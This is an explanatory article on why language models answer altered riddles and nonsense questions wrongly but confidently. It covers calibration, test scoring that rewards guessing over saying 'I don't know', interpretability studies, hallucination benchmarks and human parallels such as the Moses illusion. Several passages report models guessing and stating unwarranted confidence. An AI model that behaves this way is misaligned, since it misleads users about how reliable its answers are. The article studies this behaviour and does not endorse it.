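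Language models process text in a series of layers, each passing numbers to the next. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a question had a hidden requirement, such as the need to bring the car. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open models.

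They then tested whether the information affected the answer. They ran each model on a prompt that stated the requirement outright, copied the numbers from one layer, and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that only implied the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 on average, and had a much smaller effect when the requirement didn't apply. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect, although the probe had detected the information there too.

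The probe results are evidence against simple ignorance, but they aren't conclusive, because questions with and without the requirement differ in wording and a probe may partly detect that difference. The experiment also doesn't show what blocks the information in GPT-OSS-20B.

In their behavioral tests, the larger GPT-OSS-120B missed real requirements more often than it applied nonexistent ones. The human-checked pairs in *The Model Says Walk*, by an overlapping team, showed the opposite, so whether a model seems to ignore requirements or invent them may depend heavily on the questions.

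In another experiment, described in *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) disabled part of a network to see if the influence of an irrelevant detail would disappear. They wrote 155 groups of four physics problems. The problems in each group differ in one detail, and the researchers used algebra software to prove that this detail can't affect the answer. In one group, a 2 kg object moves at 6 meters per second in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square meters. Its kinetic energy is 36 joules in all four problems.

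Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly all four times, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer was almost three times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest. Changing the detail cut this probability by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 groups in the main analysis for Qwen, and in 23% of the groups for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest effects came from numbers close to the answer. When the answer was a torque of 6.928 and the problem also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

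Mishra and colleagues then disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. On 20 groups of problems where a misleading number had a strong effect, this eliminated the drop in probability. One head accounted for nearly all of this effect. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and disabling the heads did not reduce accuracy on 40 other groups.

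This is direct evidence that a specific part of the network lets an irrelevant number influence the answer. However, the intervention overshot, making the model more confident in the correct answer when the prompt contained the misleading number than when it contained the original one. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a reasoning model from DeepSeek, so the finding may be specific to Qwen.

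## Why are the wrong answers given with confidence?

A misleading surface feature can explain why a model picks a particular wrong answer, but not why it gives that answer confidently. A model could recommend walking to the car wash and still add that it isn't sure. Researchers test whether a model is overconfident by comparing its confidence with how often it is right.

### What calibration measures

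Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. A calibrated model would get about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Suppose it also states 60% confidence in another 100 answers and gets 55 right, a gap of 5 points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each group by its share of the answers:

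½ × 30 + ½ × 5 = 17.5 points

Predictions can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A model might state 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, get 900 of 980 ordinary questions right, and fail all 20 altered riddles. It would look perfectly calibrated overall because 90% of its answers were right, but its confidence on the riddles would be 90 percentage points too high.

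Models are likely to be overconfident on altered problems because an altered riddle looks as familiar as the original, and familiarity is usually a good reason for confidence. No specific answer to a nonsense input can be right, so any confidence in one is too high. The classifiers remained highly confident on scrambled sentences even after researchers had calibrated them on normal ones.

### Stated confidence after a small change

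Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how small edits to a question affect a model's stated confidence. They asked models for an answer and a confidence percentage. In one method, a program then substituted synonyms, swapped neighboring words or deleted words, searching for a version that lowered the model's stated confidence. The edits were meant to preserve the question's meaning, so the right answer should have stayed the same.

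The table shows some of the results for this method. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model and test | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 94.1% | 93.4% | 21.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MedMCQA, with written reasoning | 96.6% | 94.8% | 24.0% | 71.8% |
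| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 87.1% | 83.1% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MedMCQA, with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |

More than a fifth of GPT-3.5's right answers changed, but its average confidence fell by less than two points, even though the program was designed to lower it. If a model gives different answers to two versions of the same multiple-choice question, at least one is wrong. If GPT-3.5's confidence had reflected how easily its answers changed, it would have been much lower.

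The program tried several edits on each question, so the figures show how easily answers can change, not how often they change in ordinary use. Deleting a word can also change the question's meaning, in which case a new answer may be correct. Both models are also old. Even without edits, the confidence a model states depends partly on how it is asked. When Obadinma and Zhu asked GPT-3.5 to rate each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure, its average confidence on the original TruthfulQA questions was 69% instead of 94%.

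### Training that replaces "I don't know"

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model's probabilities for some group of texts were consistently too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements. Later training can undo this calibration. OpenAI reprints two charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers, but matched less well afterwards.

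Later training also affects whether a model answers at all. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer versions of three model families, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and converting information from one format to another. The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant (any reply that doesn't answer the question).

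Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where early models would have avoided answering. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

The comparison needs care because an untrained model may avoid a question by drifting off topic, which is not evidence of uncertainty. The study also includes no models later than GPT-4. Still, a wrong answer that looks right is more harmful than an irrelevant one, and the training that made models useful also made these plausible wrong answers more common.

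### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's paper of September 2025 on hallucinations, or plausible false statements, offers an explanation that starts with pretraining. A language model can double as a classifier that separates valid statements from false ones: it accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. The paper proves that a calibrated model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate:

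generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − correction terms

The correction terms are small when the model is calibrated and false statements far outnumber valid ones. Birthdays meet the second condition, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, no pattern reveals it, and the classifier can do little better than chance. Doubling its error rate of nearly one half gives nearly 1, so the model will almost always generate a wrong date. A related result applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays do, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

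This part of the argument fits invented birthdays better than altered riddles, which the model gets wrong because it has learned the famous answer too well. OpenAI also attributes some errors to questions unlike the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, but analyzes them in less detail.

The paper argues that later training often fails to teach models to admit ignorance because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from answering and none from abstaining, so even a wild guess improves its expected score. Of ten popular tests that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its guidelines, an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a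 fair answer containing false statements.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. The penalty that achieves this is *t*/(1 − *t*), and the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

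*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct figure of 3 and adds evidence that ordinary scoring favors guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking by accuracy put o4-mini first even though it was less reliable. When the instructions explained how errors would count, so that the model could tell when a wrong guess carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

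They also tried a simple method of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The method suits guesses that change from one attempt to the next, so it would help less with an altered riddle if the model gives the famous answer both times.

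### Objections to the incentive explanation

The argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but it doesn't establish that the rewards caused the guessing. The original GPT-3 answered nonsense questions before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Scores can affect a model only to the extent that developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but don't measure the effect by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

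A penalty also works only if the model's estimate of its own chances is roughly right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the original answer when the puzzle has been altered. By that estimate, answering has a better expected score than abstaining unless the penalty exceeds 0.95/0.05 = 19 points. A penalty of 3 would prevent many guesses about obscure birthdays but not this error. Kalai and colleagues found the four newer models overconfident even when the question stated the scoring, so announcing a penalty doesn't by itself make a model abstain often enough.

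When a question is nonsense, answering "I don't know" leaves the user unaware that the question is faulty, so the scoring would need to give more credit for pointing out the fault than for abstaining.

Long answers are even harder to grade this way. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the researcher Erik Velldal expects an "I don't know" option to reduce hallucinations if developers include it when they evaluate models during training. But he finds it hard to see how the option would work when someone asks for a summary of a subject. One false sentence in a biography doesn't make the whole text wrong, and the model can't usefully decline the whole task because of one doubtful date. OpenAI acknowledges that grading such texts needs to account for degrees of error.

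The explanation also does little to account for the confident tone. If a grader looks only at the final answer, "probably Sydney" and "Sydney" get the same score, so right-or-wrong grading rewards giving an answer but not necessarily sounding sure of it. The paper covers only the decision about what to answer and leaves hedging and other ways of expressing doubt for later work.

OpenAI says that wrong answers are not inevitable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the sense the proof uses, because its replies would not resemble ordinary text. The proof therefore covers models fresh from pretraining and places no such limit on finished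 chatbots.

### When a name looks familiar

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for what determines whether it answers a question or declines. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with an approximation built from features, patterns of activity that people can often interpret. They then traced how the features influenced each other and the answer.

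Researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When someone asks it a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active unless other features, such as those that respond to well-known names, suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognizes his name, which weakens the "can't answer" signal, and it replies "basketball". It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. But when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered and fairly consistently claimed that he plays chess.

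The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues propose that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default signal, so the model produced a plausible title even though it did not know which papers he had written.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between fame and errors, because changing the features changed the model's behavior. It also shows how something as superficial as the familiarity of a name can determine whether a model answers, as well as what it answers. But the evidence comes from one model released in 2024, and the researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

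The mechanism covers questions about people and other named things. The familiar wording of an altered riddle might suppress doubt in the same way, but this experiment did not test that. The mechanism also doesn't clearly apply to "How much does red weigh?", which contains no name for the model to recognize or fail to recognize. And it concerns whether a model answers or declines, so it doesn't explain why a model that answers leaves out words like "perhaps".

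### How often leading models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models' factual knowledge across more than 40 topics and allows them to decline to answer. At its launch in November, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

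wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%. A model that gets 90 right, answers 5 wrongly and declines 5 has the same rate but gives a quarter as many wrong answers. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

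In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Differences in effort settings are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Developers who compete on the same public tests have evidently made different choices, which suggests that those tests are not the whole explanation.

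A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. In an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or nearly three-quarters of those it didn't answer correctly. Its high accuracy put its net score within a point of the top, even though it usually guessed instead of declining when it didn't have the right answer.

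A net score is also a penalty scheme of the kind that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, so guessing lowers the expected score only when the guess is more likely wrong than right.

These questions have answers, so the test measures how models handle gaps in their knowledge, not whether they notice a faulty question. A model may be good at one and not the other. Anthropic's models led the earlier test of pushback against nonsense and Google's did much worse, but in this test the Gemini models guess far less often than Claude Opus 5.5. The two tests used different versions of the models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

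### Fluent answers and readers' trust

An assured tone matters more when readers don't discount it. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that a chatbot's conversational manner makes people more likely to trust misinformation, McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less people held on to their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgment, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question. The researchers also found that tools for checking information can make users more skeptical.

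In a 2026 study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct information, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. If the people whose preferences developers use to train chatbots react the same way, training will reward a fluent, assured style whether or not the answer is right. The study did not test this, but it would help explain the confident tone, which scoring rules do not explain.

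## Do people make the same mistakes?

Psychologists studied confident answers to faulty questions long before chatbots existed. In their best-known example, they ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The right response is to object to the false premise, as it is for a chatbot that gets a nonsense question.

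In *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner (2002) uses the term "semantic illusion" for cases where someone knows the facts but understands a sentence as if a wrong word were the right word it resembles. The comparison with models is useful because ignorance doesn't explain these mistakes.

### How often do people miss Moses?

Erickson and Mattson, who first reported the Moses illusion in 1981, told their participants that some questions might be unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time. Büttner lists the same figure in a table of two decades of research. Others cite a rate of about 80%. The 52.3% is an average over four questions, so the rate for the Moses question alone may have been higher or lower.

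How often people miss the error depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Büttner compared questions with statements directly and also found that people missed more errors in questions. In a French study from 1988, people missed the wrong name 34.1% of the time when the sentence emphasized something else, but only 9.2% of the time when it began with the equivalent of "It was Moses who".

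### Why people notice Nixon

In 1991 Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, summarize.

Reder and Kusbit found that people were faster and more accurate when told to ignore small errors in questions than when told to catch them. This suggests that people don't simply notice the errors and politely ignore them. If they did, spotting a faulty question should be easier than answering it as intended, which would take the extra step of overlooking the fault.

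Skipping over the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why people miss the mistake. When the researchers showed questions one word at a time, people spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the mistake as when they caught it, and if anything longer.

A third possibility is that people can't recall the relevant fact quickly enough. But studying the facts beforehand made them faster and more knowledgeable, and hardly better at catching mistakes. According to Büttner, they missed 31% of the mistakes after studying and 35% without studying.

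The remaining explanation was partial matching. People rarely hear a question in the exact words in which they learned the answer, so memory has to tolerate some mismatch. If enough of the question fits a stored fact, the answer comes to mind and the search stops. Moses fits the story of the Ark fairly well because he, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible. Replacing Noah with Richard Nixon, who doesn't fit, eliminated the illusion.

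Partial matching is a form of surface reliance. Similarity to a known fact usually points to the right answer, but here it determines the answer even though one word makes that answer wrong.

People are also more likely to miss a mistake when it fits the surrounding situation. Barton and Sanford (1993), whose results Büttner also tabulates, had people read about an accident and asked them where to bury the survivors. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. The question is equally absurd in both cases, but burials fit a plane crash better. In another version, only 23% noticed the problem when asked where to bury "the surviving dead".

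### Warnings and payment

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people would do better with a clear chance to object and a reason to be careful. In four experiments, 914 participants each answered 40 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions contained a mistake, such as "Gorbachev was the leader of which capitalist country?" The instructions warned people that some questions had no answer, and every question included an option for saying so.

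The illusion persisted in the first experiment, where 98 students gave the illusory answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In the second, 200 people online did so for 53%, even though the option now read "This question can't be answered in this form". Lack of knowledge explained very little of this. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions for which a person could later supply the right name or word, the rate fell from 54% to 52%.

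In the car-wash research's online experiment, people were poor at telling faulty questions from normal ones. They objected to about 32% of the faulty questions and 2% of the normal ones, which gives a selectivity score (correct detections minus false alarms) of 0.30. The people who rated CORE-100's questions scored 0.867, so people's ability to catch a decisive detail depends greatly on the material.

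In the last two experiments, some participants gained 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty for models. Across both experiments, the rate of illusory answers was 45% without payment and 39% with the higher payment. People did not give significantly more right answers, but they chose "don't know" more often, which suggests that the penalty made them more cautious without making them better at finding the mistakes.

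Kamas and colleagues had seen a similar effect with emphasis. Before the test, their participants studied the true facts with "NOAH" in capitals, "TWO" in capitals, or no capitals. The "NOAH" group later missed 24% of the mistakes, compared with 33% for the "TWO" group and 29% for the group that saw no capitals. But the "NOAH" group also did slightly worse on normal questions, getting 90% right instead of 93% or 94%. After accounting for participants' general readiness to object, Kamas and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups told faulty questions from normal ones. In a later experiment, capitalizing the incorrect word in the question itself did improve detection, although it also made people readier to object.

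Warning models can have the same side effect. The prompt that taught GPT-3 to reject nonsense also made it reject sensible questions, and most of the instructions Li and colleagues tried did not improve selectivity.

### Do people sense that something is wrong?

People who miss the mistake may still have a faint sense of it. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 American adults to answer each question twice. Participants had to give their first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, but could take as long as they liked over the second. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

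On normal questions, people were right 89% of the time in their hurried first answers and 92% after unlimited time to reflect. On faulty questions, they were right 20% of the time at first and 36% after reflection. When people's final answer to a faulty question was right, their first answer had already been right almost half the time.

When people hurriedly gave wrong answers to faulty questions, their confidence averaged 72%, compared with 90% when they answered normal questions correctly. Beucler and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that people partly detect the mistake. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it leaves out wrong answers to normal questions, about which people were only 40% confident. Combining right and wrong answers narrows the gap, with confidence averaging roughly 85% for normal questions and 77% for faulty ones.

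This doubt offers little protection, because 72% confidence is still far too high for an answer that is certainly wrong, and people had less doubt about the questions that fooled the most people. A model that gives a famous answer to an altered riddle may have the same problem, since an altered riddle that closely resembles the original contains fewer signs that the famous answer is wrong.

The experiments on people and on GPT-3.5 measured different things, so their results are hard to compare, although GPT-3.5's looks worse. Its stated confidence fell by less than two points when small edits changed many of its answers, but those edits were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. A fair test would have people and current models rate their confidence on the same faulty questions.

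### The age of the captain

Schoolchildren misuse irrelevant numbers in much the same way as the models do. In one problem, a flock contains 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and the question is how old the shepherd is. In a French version, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is the captain's age. Neither problem has an answer, but about three in four children give a number.

That figure became widely known through Katherine Merseth's 1993 essay *How Old Is the Shepherd?*, which attributes it to other researchers and draws on the work of the Swiss educational psychologist Kurt Reusser. One child in the essay reasons aloud that 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 are both too big, then divides 125 by 5 and concludes that the shepherd is 25. In the French study, published in 1980, a similar proportion of pupils, 76 of 97, used the numbers to work out the captain's age.

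The usual explanation is that children learn this habit in class. Nearly every textbook problem has an answer, and the text usually gives only the numbers needed to find it. A child can therefore do well by looking for a calculation that uses all the numbers and gives a reasonable result. Children also learn that they are expected to solve problems rather than question them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the kiwi errors in much the same way. The explanation for nonsense questions is also similar, since school tests and model tests both tend to give more credit for an answer than for an objection.

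But the child who rejected 130 knew that a shepherd can't be that old, so the child was paying attention to meaning and may have given a number because the teacher seemed to want one. A wrong answer to this problem is therefore weak evidence of what a child understands, and of how adults outside a classroom would respond. In Jia and Liang's reading test, which used a milder kind of distraction, an added sentence lowered adults' score by only about three points.

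### Changes that help people and hurt models

In the cases so far, people make errors much like those of models. Their results differ when a change makes a tricky problem easy.

Cognitive reflection tests consist of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

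Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, altered three types of problem from such tests. In one original problem, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day and reaches the whole city on day 6, so half the city was infected on day 5. In the altered version, the number grows by the same amount every day, so infecting half the city takes half the time, or 3 days.

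They gave the problems to GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4, and told the models to think step by step. An answer counted as right only if the method was right too.

| Original problem | Altered problem | Models' average accuracy | Errors that reused the old method | Effect of the change on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the prices of two items | Find a total distance when two routes overlap | 99.1% → 1.5% | 95.9% | Accuracy fell by 14% |
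| People work together to make products | People walk together | 73.3% → 27.5% | 52.8% | Easier |
| A number keeps doubling | A number grows by a fixed amount | 86.8% → 12.5% | 51.4% | Easier |

In the second type, the models often included the number of walkers in the calculation, as if two people walking together covered twice the distance. These problems were easier than the originals, so lack of skill can't readily explain why the models did worse. The first type is weaker evidence, because the overlapping routes made the problem harder for people too.

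The human results are rough. Ma and colleagues recruited five researchers from their own laboratory, and each answered a fifth of the problems while writing out the steps. Scientists working carefully are not typical of the public, which often falls for the original problems. The researchers' answers can show that two of the changes made the problems easier, but not how much better people in general do than language models.

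The models are also old. The newest one that Ma and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, did well when the numbers changed but averaged only 10% when the underlying principle changed. Later models have improved on problems of this sort, including o3 on the altered puzzles from Malek and colleagues.

### Riddles with and without the trick

The best direct comparison is *The Riddle Riddle*, by a team at Princeton University. It tested nine models and 100 people on riddles and on altered versions without the trick. On average, the models did much better on the original riddles, while the people did much better on the altered versions.

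These opposite patterns nearly cancel out when the two kinds of riddle are averaged. The models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, so a combined score alone would have made them look almost equally good.

Each person answered three original and three altered riddles in person and on paper, with brief explanations and no time limit. The models answered without a reasoning mode and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation.

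The table shows how each model did and the share of original riddles it could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
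| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It scored higher than people both on the riddles with a trick and on the altered riddles, where the trick was removed. Its score on the altered riddles was 91% after a statistical adjustment for differences between riddles. It still did significantly worse without the trick than with it, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, while people did so in 11.6%. People therefore handle these riddles more flexibly than models do on average, but not more flexibly than every model.

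The last column partly explains the pattern. The completion test gives a model the first 40% of a riddle, which is usually enough to identify it, and the model must recall the rest, which it could hardly guess. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals.

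But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles, and their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points. Memorizing a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to give the original answer to an altered version. Fascendini and colleagues don't explain what Gemini did differently.

The models' errors were also more uniform than people's. Looking for a trick led to 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, while 57.6% of people's wrong answers to the originals came from taking the riddle literally. In many of the other cases, people probably suspected a trick but found the wrong one.

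People's score on the original riddles depends on which answers count. They score 50.5% when any answer that logically works is accepted. In a riddle about three girls who share an umbrella and stay dry, for example, the official answer is that it isn't raining, but a very big umbrella also counts. Accepting only official answers lowers the score to 36.7%. The stricter scoring makes much less difference on the altered riddles, where people still score 77.4%.

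The lenient scoring also allows some trick answers to altered riddles. A model could say that the cowboy's horse is named Sunday and still be marked correct if it added that he left on Monday. Some official answers are doubtful too. One altered riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any T's?" The official answer is no, because the word "that" contains a T. This answer uses the same trick as the original riddle, with a different letter.

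### What the comparisons leave open

People and models can both accept a flawed question because most of it fits something familiar. The Moses illusion is the clearest human example, and the plane-crash question shows that a familiar situation can have this effect as well as a familiar name. Schoolchildren, at least, also share the models' error of using every available number. Some adults may make the car-wash mistake too, although careless tapping could explain many of the wrong answers in that poll.

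People tend to miss the trick in a riddle, while most of the models find tricks in riddles that have none. The two types of reflection problem that became easier for people show a similar contrast, though the human group was very small.

Part of this contrast may arise because the models had memorized many of the original riddles, while Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who said they knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard of the horse named Sunday can't be misled by remembering it. People in the Moses experiments did know the original story, and it often misled them. People who had learned the original riddles by heart might therefore make more of the models' mistakes on the altered ones. An experiment could test this by teaching the originals to one of two groups, then giving both groups the altered versions.

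Other tests, including Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered puzzles, lack a usable human baseline. For the professional nonsense in BullshitBench, a useful baseline would come from lawyers, doctors, physicists and programmers who had no warning that a question might be meaningless. A layperson might accept or reject an invented legal term simply because they don't know the law.

A fair comparison must also test people and models under the same conditions. Beucler and colleagues gave people time to reconsider, while the riddle study gave people unlimited time but tested the models only without a reasoning mode. Running the same riddles with reasoning switched on would show how much of the models' disadvantage comes from answering immediately.

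## If people fail too, what does a model's failure show?

Critics often conclude from these errors that a model doesn't understand what it reads. Their argument has two premises:

1. A system that understood the question would not give this answer.
2. The model gives this answer.

If both are true, the model does not understand the question. Understanding here can mean the ability, with or without consciousness, to work out what is being asked and answer accordingly, even when the wording suggests something else.

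Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from errors like the one about the small kiwis that models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The errors alone don't establish this, because a system could misunderstand some questions and reason well about others.

### People who understand also make mistakes

One objection is that the first premise is false because people are often counterexamples to it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many adults answer "two," though they usually know the story of Noah and have no trouble with the sentence. If that mistake proved a lack of understanding, we would have to conclude that many adults don't understand a simple question.

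Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. The idea comes from animal research, where some experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, but treated the results as comparable. Buckner also distrusts words like "real" and "genuine", because a critic can redefine them whenever a machine passes a test. Some critics of neural networks have said that real learning requires being able to prove what one has learned from formal definitions, a standard by which children never really learn to walk or talk.

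The critic's best reply is to drop the premise that understanding rules out error. People who understand do make mistakes, but their mistakes should follow a pattern. They overlook "Moses" in a question about Noah's ark but notice "Nixon", and they usually do better when a problem gets easier. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, removing the trick improved people's answers but made those of all nine models worse. The critic can therefore argue that a system that understood riddles would not do worse without the trick.

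That version is stronger, but an unusual pattern of errors may only mean that a model works differently from a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) judge a method by how widely it works, not by how human it is. They give the example of a model that adds numbers by a method no human uses. The model can add if its method works for any numbers, but not if it has only memorized a huge table of sums, because the table doesn't help with a new sum.

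The altered riddles also count against most of the models by this standard, since an answer that fits only the original wording is much like an entry in the table. But Fascendini and colleagues cite research showing that children also often apply a new strategy too widely before they learn when it is appropriate. In one study, children between three and seven gradually learned to tell questions that needed an inventive answer from ones that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one model that did well on the altered riddles, seems to have largely learned the difference as well.

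### What a cooperative reader would assume

Another objection is that the answer may not be a mistake. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that when people interpret one another, they assume that speakers are cooperating, which includes saying what is relevant and no more than is needed. A driver who has run out of gas and is told that there is a garage around the corner will assume that it is open and sells gas, although nobody said so.

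A reader who makes this assumption will expect a question to have an answer and every detail, such as the smaller kiwis, to have a purpose. Even the altered cowboy riddle suggests a catch, because it ends with "How is this possible?", which nobody would normally ask about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday.

*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this applies to mathematics too, because people write it for other people. A reader can learn something from a writer's choice of 3*x* + 9 over 3(*x* + 3), although the two are equal. In one experiment, GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then back again. Each equation came in two equivalent arrangements. The model recovered the arrangement it had started with 52% of the time and the reverse one almost never, so the word problems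 had kept some information about the arrangement.

The researchers also tested four small open models on ten mathematical rules and proofs. In nine, the models gave the usual order of steps a higher probability than all or nearly all other orders. This largely held when they reworded the proofs or replaced the variables with emojis, so memory of the exact text can't fully explain the result.

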